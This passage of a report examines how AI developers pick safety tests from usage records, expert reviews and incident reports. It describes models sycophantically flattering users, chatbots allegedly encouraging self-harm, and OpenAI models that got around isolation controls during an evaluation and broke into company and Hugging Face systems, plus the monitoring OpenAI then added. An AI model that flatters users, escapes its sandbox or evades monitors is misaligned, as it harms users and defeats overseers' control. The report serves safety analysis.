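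The scheme also has a weakness when applied to medical advice. One wrong answer about a headache has local effects, so the scheme would assign it to rapid response or routine management, neither of which calls for a test before release. But the same model gives similar answers to everyone, and a developer can look for its mistakes before release, as Google did with the first Gemini models. Waiting for user feedback would be a worse way to find them, particularly because a user whose headache was caused by an aneurysm might be unable to report the mistake.

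The report expects risks to move between groups and recommends regular reviews as capabilities spread and evidence accumulates. The Delphi results also need regular review. The experts gave their last answers in November 2025, eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody knows how they would rate the same 24 risks today.

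## Records of use: what people ask released models

A developer can learn from a taxonomy or an expert panel that people will probably ask a chatbot about a bad headache. Once the model is in use, the developer can count how many do. Usage monitoring means studying, within privacy limits, what people ask a released model. Google DeepMind relied on it for Gemini but published no figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published many figures.

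To learn what people ask released models, developers can have a language model sort each message into a fixed list of topics (automatic classification) or group similar conversations and name the groups afterwards (clustering). Users also volunteer some examples when they press a feedback button under an answer. Researchers outside the companies mostly work with public datasets of conversations that people agreed to share.

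### From conversations to a list of topics

Anthropic built a clustering tool called Clio because users' messages often contain private information and there are too many for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works in stages. Suppose a father writes that his daughter Maya has a fever. He has given her one dose of a medicine and wants to know when he can give another.

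1. Claude reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Anthropic calls each question a facet. The instructions tell Claude to leave out private details, so the answer might be "find out when to repeat a dose of a child's fever medicine", without Maya's name.
2. Another model turns that sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Sentences with similar meanings get nearby positions, even if they share few words.
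3. An algorithm called k-means groups the positions. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its sentences, and repeats until the groups settle. The father's question lands among other parents' questions about doses.
4. The program discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such tools, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum.
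5. Claude reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, perhaps "Advise parents on children's medicine doses". A model then checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.
6. The tool sorts thousands of groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start from a few dozen subjects and work down.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 made-up chats with known topics, and it identified the right broad category for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a large developer can easily afford this work.

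The lists of topics are less reliable as measurements. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research teams design studies with it. Anthropic warns in its guidance for those teams, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), that two runs will group the same conversations differently. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but the tool assigns each to only one group. The prompts also encourage Claude to describe harm clearly, so ordinary legal guidance may end up under the title "uncredentialed legal advice". Claude will find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it what went wrong in each one.

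Anthropic therefore advises against using these groups to measure how common a harm is. It recommends counting with a classifier that has fixed categories, and using the open-ended groups to see what each category contains. This approach also seems right for choosing tests. An analyst might discover from the groups that parents ask about repeat doses, and then write a category for such questions to count them.

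### From topics to test prompts

To turn a topic into a test, someone has to write questions and decide what a good answer contains. Anthropic has described a way to create new data without reusing private chats, which it uses to train Claude to refuse fewer harmless requests. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the company said it looks at the topics, then hires people and uses models to generate new data in those areas. A tester could follow the same steps.

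For the medicine group, the writers might invent a parent who gives the child's age but not her weight, a grandmother who asks in Spanish, and a father who has combined two products without noticing that both contain the same drug. A doctor would then write down what a safe answer to each must include. The usage records supply the topic and some idea of how often people ask about it, but the dangerous variations come mostly from people who know medicine.

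Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is a real case of going most of the way from records of use to tests. Researchers sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April and filtered them to unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier found 37,657 conversations, or roughly 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The researchers then measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

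The team chose to work on relationships because that subject had the largest number of sycophantic conversations, about 1,100 of some 3,400 based on the published shares. The researchers found that Claude gave in more often when users pushed back, for instance by criticising its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. They wrote artificial scenarios with these patterns and used them to train the next models.

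Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on real conversations that people had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if the model had written the earlier replies itself, which makes it harder for the model to change course. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed, since many things change between models. Choosing conversations because older models failed in them may also make a newer model look slightly better than it is, because some of those failures happened by chance.

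In this study, Anthropic put the most frequent failure first and gave no weight to how badly each answer could hurt someone. A flattering reply about a text message counted the same as one about a medicine. The researchers also found questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt, some from people who said they could not afford a professional. In April 2026, the company was still only planning to create evaluations for these high-stakes subjects, though it may have had other tests that covered some of them.

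### How often people ask sensitive questions

The best-known usage study is *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). The team, from OpenAI and universities, had language models label messages from ordinary consumer accounts without anyone reading them. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, puts the sample at 1.58 million messages. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of them, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%.

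One of the study's co-authors wrote in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that classifying messages is "an art rather than a science". A single message often lacks context that the whole conversation would supply, but some people continue one conversation indefinitely and switch between subjects.

OpenAI has continued the series as OpenAI Signals, using a million consumer messages a month and the same labelling instructions. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) gives the newest figures, for September 2026. Practical guidance had become the largest topic at 28.1%, while programming, mathematics and data analysis together had fallen from 13.5% to 4.6%.

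These topics are too broad to be much use to a safety team. Practical guidance includes tutoring and home repairs as well as health, and none of the seven main topics is specific to legal or financial questions. Much of the published research serves economists. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all matched conversations to the US government's list of job tasks. Such a list helps measure how much legal work people do with a model, but it is poorly suited to finding tenants' questions about whether they can be evicted.

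In January 2026, OpenAI estimated that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that they sent over 5% of all messages, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). They asked 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance alone. For October 2026, OpenAI estimated that users in the United States sent more than 40 million messages a week asking about health on someone else's behalf, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). A test set in which users ask only about their own health would miss these messages.

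The best outside check is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that 65,689 American adults agreed to share. A language model assigned each conversation a main subject from a list of 28, and health was the most common. The table compares the study's results with the companies' figures. The Anthropic percentages and the Rutgers figure for personal legal and official matters come from multiplying published shares.

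| Source | What was counted | Health | Law and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported by Axios | All ChatGPT messages | Over 5% | No figure |
| Rutgers University, main subject | Conversations of US adults | 10.2% | No figure |
| Rutgers University, separate classifiers | The same conversations | 22%, including emotional support | About 4% on the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation |
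| Anthropic | Claude conversations asking for personal guidance | About 1.6% of all conversations | About 0.6% on personal finance |

The share for health varies by a factor of 14, mainly because of definitions. Anthropic excluded requests for objective information, so it would count a question about whether to stop taking a drug but not one about what the drug does. Rutgers' highest figure includes any conversation in which someone sought emotional support. A developer comparing health with law has to use the same definition for both, or the comparison will mostly reflect how the categories were defined.

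ChatGPT handled over 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, even the lowest figure, 5%, would be 125 million health messages a day.

There is also some evidence about the stakes of legal and financial questions. One of the three outside groups, from Stanford University, studied about 250,000 Claude conversations and found that people handed over consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that this was most likely when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money, which is a good reason to test such requests. The "more than half" figure deserves caution, though, because Anthropic measured the tool's accuracy only on the topic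 of a conversation, which is much easier to judge than its consequences.

### What public datasets add

Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, complained to Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that no independent source could corroborate the companies' reports. Reuel's project, the AI Observatory, combined 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. The Rutgers panel is much larger and partly addresses her complaint, but people who agree to share their chats may ask their most private questions elsewhere.

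Older public datasets are less representative. *WildChat* (2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, which may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests, as *Trust No Bot* (2024) points out. WildChat's later data also contains huge spikes of apparently automated use, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excludes everything from September 2024 onwards from its main analysis. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) collected a million conversations from a website where people could compare chatbots, and many of those visitors were trying to find the models' limits.

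These skews make the datasets poor for estimating how common each use is, but useful for finding test questions. The LMSYS researchers deliberately kept unsafe conversations for safety research. WildChat also contains kinds of use that companies leave out of their summaries, such as erotic content, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes is not mentioned in recent company reports. Anyone can read the text of the conversations, including some personal information that automatic filters missed.

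### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, after lawsuits and reported deaths had drawn attention to distressed users, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many people showed signs of three problems in a given week. The last column of the table applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number OpenAI reported around that time.

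| Sign in the conversation | Weekly users | Messages | People at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. The percentages could also be well off, because even a small error rate can greatly distort the count of something rare. If 500 of a million messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a classifier that catches 90% of them finds 450. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, and the apparent rate is nearly three times the true one. OpenAI warns of this problem and calls the figures its best current estimates,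 which may change materially.

An error of that size matters less for prioritisation than it seems. If the true number of people with signs of suicidal planning were a third of the estimate, it would still be 400,000 a week. The estimates don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed or helped.

OpenAI already tested new models routinely on suicide and self-harm. It then added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future releases. It had started with psychosis and mania because these emergencies are relatively common and tend to be severe, which is close to ranking by expected harm.

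OpenAI describes five steps: map the possible harms, begin to measure them, check the definitions with outside experts, change the model or product, and measure again. It uses records of real conversations in the second step, alongside tests and user research. OpenAI therefore had to identify a harm before it could measure it, whereas Anthropic designed Clio partly to find harms that nobody had identified.

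OpenAI staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, and built sets of more than 1,000 conversations for each subject, choosing cases likely to make a model fail. On the emotional reliance set, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Because the test cases are unusually hard, the 3% failure rate does not directly measure how often the model fails in ordinary conversations. The clinicians who graded answers agreed on what a good one was 71% to 77% of the time.

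### An invented comparison of health and weapons

The following invented example shows how far a count of requests gets a developer that wants to rank two risks by expected harm.

Suppose people send a model 100 million health requests a week, and 2% of the answers, or two million, are unsafe. If one in 10,000 of those unsafe answers causes a serious injury, they cause 200 serious injuries a week.

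Suppose the same model also gives 10 harmful answers a week to people who want to build a weapon. Each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000, or 10 a week. If the chance is one in 10,000 instead, the expected number is 1,000 a week.

At the lower probability, many people would put health first, but not those who think a death is more than 20 times as bad as a serious injury. At the higher probability, weapons clearly come first. If a death and a serious injury counted the same, the two risks would be equal at a probability of one in 50,000, and nobody can measure whether the real probability is higher or lower than that.

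Waiting for evidence doesn't help much either. Ten harmful answers a week make 520 a year. If one in 10,000 led to an attack, there would be an attack about once every 19 years, compared with once every 1,900 years or so if the rate were one in a million. A year without an attack is 95% likely in the first case and almost certain in the second, so it would do little to show which rate is right.

The health figures are also uncertain, but a developer can reduce this uncertainty by counting the requests with a classifier and having doctors grade a sample of the answers. It is harder to estimate what share of unsafe answers cause injuries, because transcripts don't show what happens after the conversation. Anthropic proposes interviewing users after they receive guidance, which could give a rough estimate for common harms but could not provide the probability of a weapons attack. A severity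 threshold like OpenAI's lets a company avoid comparing these two kinds of risk.

### What the records miss

The 10 harmful answers in the example are only those the developer knows about. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, but Tamkin and colleagues say it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Someone planning an attack can also disguise the purpose of a question or divide the work among several models. Published statistics may leave out even known abuse. For example, OpenAI excluded banned users from its analysis *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

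Anthropic uses a separate version of its usage-analysis tool for safety work. This version drops the minimum group size and the privacy check on summaries, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The company used it to find a network of accounts generating spam to manipulate search engines, though no single conversation broke the rules.

Staff also compared Clio's ratings with those of Anthropic's existing safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and wrongly flagged job applications and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. These errors all involved behaviour common enough to form a group. To detect lone attackers, Tamkin and colleagues rely on other methods, including tests before release.

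Records of use also can't show what people will do with new abilities, because nobody has used them yet. Images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8% of ChatGPT requests between July 2024 and September 2026, according to Rijo, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) links recent growth to a new image feature. A developer that planned its tests from the 2024 records would have given images very little attention. Models can also change people's habits without a new feature. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that conversations in which people followed a suggestion from the model quadrupled over the study period, and that the shift was clearest after the release of GPT-4o.

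A current example is ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their health data and apps (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, January 2026). Questions about a full medical history may differ a good deal from those in the old records, where users typed in whatever they thought relevant.

Developers say they watch new features closely from the start. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, the company ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which the model did so, and used the results to refine its safeguards. This monitoring shortens the delay before a developer notices an unexpected use but can't eliminate it.

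The published figures also omit whole groups of users. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their research results, as did Anthropic's outside partners. OpenAI Signals covers only individual accounts and excludes people who declare an age under 18. An insurer's claims assistant or a clinic's chatbot may run on the same model, but its conversations are not counted in the topic shares. A wrong answer from such a service could do more damage because it seems to have an institution's backing. For safety investigations, Anthropic does examine part of the traffic from customers who build on its models, but it exempts some trusted organisations whose agreements forbid it to keep their data.

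Privacy rules limit how far developers can check and reuse what they find. If a badly worded question puts conversations in the wrong group, researchers can't read the conversations to discover the mistake. Anthropic's outside partners therefore tested their questions first on WildChat, where they could read everything. WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude, and Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. The company removed one facet from the University of Oxford's results because it suspected the prompt was badly phrased.

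Staff have permission to read conversations that users submit through a feedback button. But people have to notice something about an answer before they rate it, and a father who asks how much medicine to give his feverish child may not know that the dose in the answer was wrong.

Anthropic also paid for specialists at Imperial College London to test its privacy protections. They spent two weeks trying to identify users from the outside groups' results and failed, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular piece of software. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users for each group of conversations in future research studies. This should protect people better, but it will also remove more small topics from the results that outsiders can see.

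## Case reports: harms that were noticed only after release or during testing

User feedback can also mislead a developer when people like an answer that is bad for them. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, excessively flattering.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update, described the company's usual checks before a launch. Staff ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, including personality. Experienced model designers also talked to the model at length, which the company calls "vibe checks". The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results more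 to track progress than to block a launch. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while the company looked at their ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as they wanted. It endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the fault had reached many people. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter statement, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

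The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal, a score that steers the model during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI released the model because the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B tests liked it, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

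The A/B result was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test. A small trial is also likely to miss rare harm. If, hypothetically, flattery pushes one user in 100,000 into doing something dangerous, a trial with 50,000 users has a 61% chance of including no such cases, but about 5,000 would occur among 500 million users.

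OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a rough measurement or the testers' impressions. The second change matters more because it could catch faults that nobody has written a test for. But it leaves open how strong testers' doubts must be to block a launch, and someone will have to press those doubts the next time the ratings look good.

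OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle. It normally reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new product features, so a change to an existing model's personality probably received little red-teaming. Google DeepMind's rule for reassessing new versions of a model has a similar weakness because it depends on new capabilities, and GPT-4o became worse for its users without needing any.

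In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, compared the longer one to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. The comparison is fair, because OpenAI described its decision, the evidence for and against it at the time, and why it chose wrongly. OpenAI did not report how many testers had doubts or whether the update had hurt anyone.

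OpenAI also admitted that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Lawsuits soon drew much more attention to this use.

### Users in crisis and teenagers

At the time of the update, OpenAI's launch tests included questions about suicide but not about emotional reliance, in which a person comes to depend on a chatbot. Research on emotional reliance was still under way.

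Several families say that chatbots contributed to a death. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites an October 2024 complaint against Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI. A 14-year-old had died by suicide in February 2024, and the complaint alleges that the companion had cultivated dependency and ignored the teenager's suicidal thoughts. The paper also cites a November 2025 CNN report in which parents said that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. By August 2026, OpenAI faced multiple lawsuits over young people who had been harmed or had died, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

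A legal complaint gives one side's account. Transcripts can show what a chatbot said to someone, but it is much harder to establish what that person would have done without it. Knowing what the chatbot said is often enough for choosing tests. If a model encourages a suicidal person even once, its developer has a reason to test for that behaviour, whatever a court later decides about the cause of death.

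A developer that followed only its own incidents would have missed earlier warnings about other companies' products. Williams and Scurrell mention that Italy's data protection authority restricted the companion app Replika in February 2023 over missing age checks. In June 2023, an eating-disorder helpline withdrew a chatbot that had given harmful weight-loss advice.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests in October 2025, but long conversations remained a problem. A test that scores one answer to one message can miss a user who gets worse over several hours, or a model that gradually stops objecting. In April 2026, OpenAI was still promising to explain how it recognised "subtle warning signs across long, high-stakes conversations". Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quoted the statement and criticised its lack of detail.

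For minors, OpenAI mostly changed the product. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (OpenAI, July 2026) argued that teenagers should have access, with protections designed for them, because nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure is weak evidence about safety, since a teenager can ask for homework help and talk about self-harm in the same week.

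ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky describe it as a mode that starts automatically when a user is known or suspected to be a teenager. It has more content safeguards, more parental controls and notifications, and limits on how far ChatGPT may present itself as human. They approve of a separate experience for minors but want evidence that the protections work.

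Their organisation, the Youth AI Safety Institute of the children's media group Common Sense Media, then looked for that evidence by testing more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, as advertised, but other protections failed, and some had become worse in the new mode. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent's account received an alert.

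Twelve accounts is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out a system that works reliably. If the system sent alerts for even one account in four, the chance of seeing none across twelve accounts would be about 3%. But the accounts were all new, and the alerts may have failed for the same reason each time, so they might work better on older accounts.

The missing alerts also show a limit of testing only the model. A developer could grade every answer about self-harm as excellent and never learn that the product wasn't sending alerts to parents. To catch that failure, a tester has to set up a teen account and a parent account, type as a teenager would, and check whether the alert reaches the parent's phone.

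Then, in April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* addressed violence against other people, including mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against public officials. The company said it trained ChatGPT to distinguish people who want to understand such events, or write fiction about them, from people who might carry them out. Futurism pointed to lawsuits accusing OpenAI of failing to report a school shooter.

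On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention. The first is due in early 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). So far, OpenAI has only announced changes to ChatGPT. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even when the question looks harmless. Users of any age will get less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after repeated cases. The company also said it had strengthened its system for predicting which users are under 18.

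Testers can check whether ChatGPT follows these rules, but they also need to measure how much the rules limit legitimate uses. For example, a student writing an essay on a past attack will now get a less detailed answer. Constantin reports that people can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs. A good test set would include such questions to make sure the model doesn't refuse them.

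OpenAI also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. This shows that the company acts on some conversations, but nobody can judge how well the system works without also knowing how many dangerous conversations it missed and how many of the people it reported meant no harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, harm occurred during an internal OpenAI safety evaluation that tested its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

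Cybersecurity was one of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories, so the company was testing for it as a high-priority risk. But those tests mainly measure what a model could do for an attacker, and no human attacker was involved in this case. The risk of models acting on their own fell largely under two Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, which OpenAI had not promised to test at every release.

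Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. This monitoring did not cover every training run or every use of a model with tools.

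Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI, writes that an OpenAI team had noticed a warning sign as early as May, when agents working on separate tasks were communicating with one another, but that its significance "wasn't understood at the time". The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off had also noticed something odd, and in both cases no rule obliged anyone to stop.

The Preparedness Framework was little help here because its rule on safeguards during development covers only models rated Critical. OpenAI first gave a model that rating in September 2026, so in July it had not applied the rule to any model.

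### What OpenAI changed, and the unfinished rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a long list of changes. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

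OpenAI had to move its research into more secure environments one workload at a time, starting with safety and alignment research. Many other workloads involving Astra, its next model, stayed paused until they met the new standard. The company also began to require stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also introducing alignment and security measures earlier in development.

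OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. Detectors read the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and why. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

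OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin called it "a fifth of the machine", which overstates the share because some work is not monitored. Developers rarely publish such figures for a safety measure. OpenAI began the monitoring only after an incident, and would have found it hard to justify using that much computing power in June, when it did not believe that the model needed monitoring.

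In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had decided to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. The break-in was one reason, and separate evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity was another. Axios reports that OpenAI presented the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards. Because the two causes arose within weeks of each other, outsiders can't tell how much of the rewrite was due to the break-in.

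OpenAI does not appear to have finished rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework when it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include a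 new Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI used to ask mainly whether a finished model was safe to release, and it now also asks whether a model is safe to keep training and testing. Until OpenAI publishes the new version, outsiders can't tell whether undermining safeguards will become a Tracked Category, or whether the company will change the five criteria that kept it off the list.

### What collections of incidents add

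Reported AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Williams and Scurrell, who cite these counts, read the increase as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it.

Incident counts alone don't show whether using AI has become riskier. Incidents grew 2.4-fold in two years, but if the use of AI grew fourfold over the same period, the number of incidents per use fell by about 40%. Journalists may also be reporting more incidents because they have become more interested in the subject. But Williams and Scurrell consider the counts severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and laws require reports only of very serious events.

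The paper's own analysis covers documented harms from 2017 to 2026. It gives no total number of cases and no rule for including them, so it is a review of selected examples and can't be used to calculate rates. The examples involve smart toys, facial recognition and insurance software as well as chatbots. The paper's main idea is to sort harms by the age of the person affected, whereas most taxonomies sort them by what the system did wrong. The table gives some of the paper's examples and the tests it recommends for each age group.

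| Age | Documented or alleged harm | What they would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | A voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a live plug | Whether the system gives unsafe instructions, and what children believe it is |
| 13 to 17 | Companion chatbots allegedly encouraged dependency | How easily users can stop, and how the system behaves when they are distressed |
| 18 to 25 | A chatbot allegedly helped to radicalise a man before a violent crime | Whether users check doubtful answers, and how well they work unaided |
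| 26 to 64 | Lawyers filed briefs that cited invented precedents | How often users challenge wrong answers |
| 65 and over | An insurer's software allegedly denied care to elderly patients | How users respond to persuasive or authoritative messages |

Williams and Scurrell argue that these incidents all happened because developers test their systems with a typical adult in mind. This explains the cases involving children well, but it explains the lawyers' cases poorly, since they were typical adults. It also doesn't fit the software that denies care to patients, which would do so however alert the patient was. These objections don't undermine their practical advice, which is to count the tests, baselines for comparing results, and thresholds for raising the alarm that exist for each age group and type of risk. A developer that did this could see that it had, say, forty tests for adults and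 none for people over 65.

They write that people have consistently detected the failures affecting young children "reactively", after the developers' own reviews had missed them. They also argue that fixed tests of content before release cannot, even in principle, detect dependency and other harms that build up over months.

The first finding is partly a result of the kind of evidence used. A harm that a developer catches before release never becomes a public incident, so a collection of public incidents consists almost entirely of harms that developers didn't catch in time. It would look the same whether developers had caught 10% of dangerous faults or 99%. To learn how well early testing works, researchers would need companies' internal records of the faults they fixed.

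The claim about slow harms is stronger, though "in principle" overstates it. Testing before release cannot observe six months of growing dependency, but it can check whether a model discourages a lonely user from seeing friends, which is a plausible early step toward dependency. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance try to do this.

Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that the public record overrepresents severe cases, large organisations and incidents from rich Western countries. Where the record has few cases, as for people aged 18 to 25, they attribute this to a lack of monitoring rather than a lack of risk. The effects of AI are also difficult to separate from those of family, school and money, as are the effects of age from those of growing up in a particular generation. Both have belonged to OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers. They know this kind of testing first-hand, and their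 proposed remedy, independent evaluation, would increase demand for it.

### How far an incident should change the tests

One confirmed incident proves that a failure can happen and that the existing checks missed it, but not how often it happens. Suppose harm A injures 20 people a year and half of the cases reach the news, while harm B injures 5,000 and one case in 1,000 does. The news would then report ten cases of A and five of B, although B injures 250 times as many people. Harms like A tend to leave a transcript and a family who look for an explanation. Wrong medical advice resembles B, because a patient who recovers slowly may never connect the delay with a chatbot's answer.

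A developer that follows the news will therefore tend to test for the kind of harm that caused the latest scandal. Its staff write several hundred prompts resembling the case that embarrassed the company, train the model until it passes, and have less time for other risks. A sycophancy test would not have revealed the missing alerts to parents, and testing for both problems would not have stopped the agents at OpenAI. Lawsuits add to the pressure because a company that fails to fix a publicised fault will have trouble defending itself when the fault recurs.

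The argument for giving incidents a lot of weight is that foresight tends to produce long, unranked lists of harms. OpenAI's staff had already discussed sycophancy and written a rule against it, but they built a launch test for it only after a sycophantic model was released. Incidents seldom add new harms to the list, as Li and colleagues found, but they often raise the priority of known ones.

Case reports also give other developers something specific to look for. Axios reports that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. A threat model describing an escape from a test environment might have prompted the same search earlier, but the search is harder to postpone once a competitor has reported a real case.

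The two positions are easier to reconcile for common harms than for catastrophic ones. After an incident involving a wrong dose, a developer can find out from its usage records within weeks whether the case was isolated or one of thousands, and then decide how much testing the problem deserves. With an engineered epidemic, the first incident might be the harm that the tests were meant to prevent.

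## Experiments: testing answers to medical and legal requests

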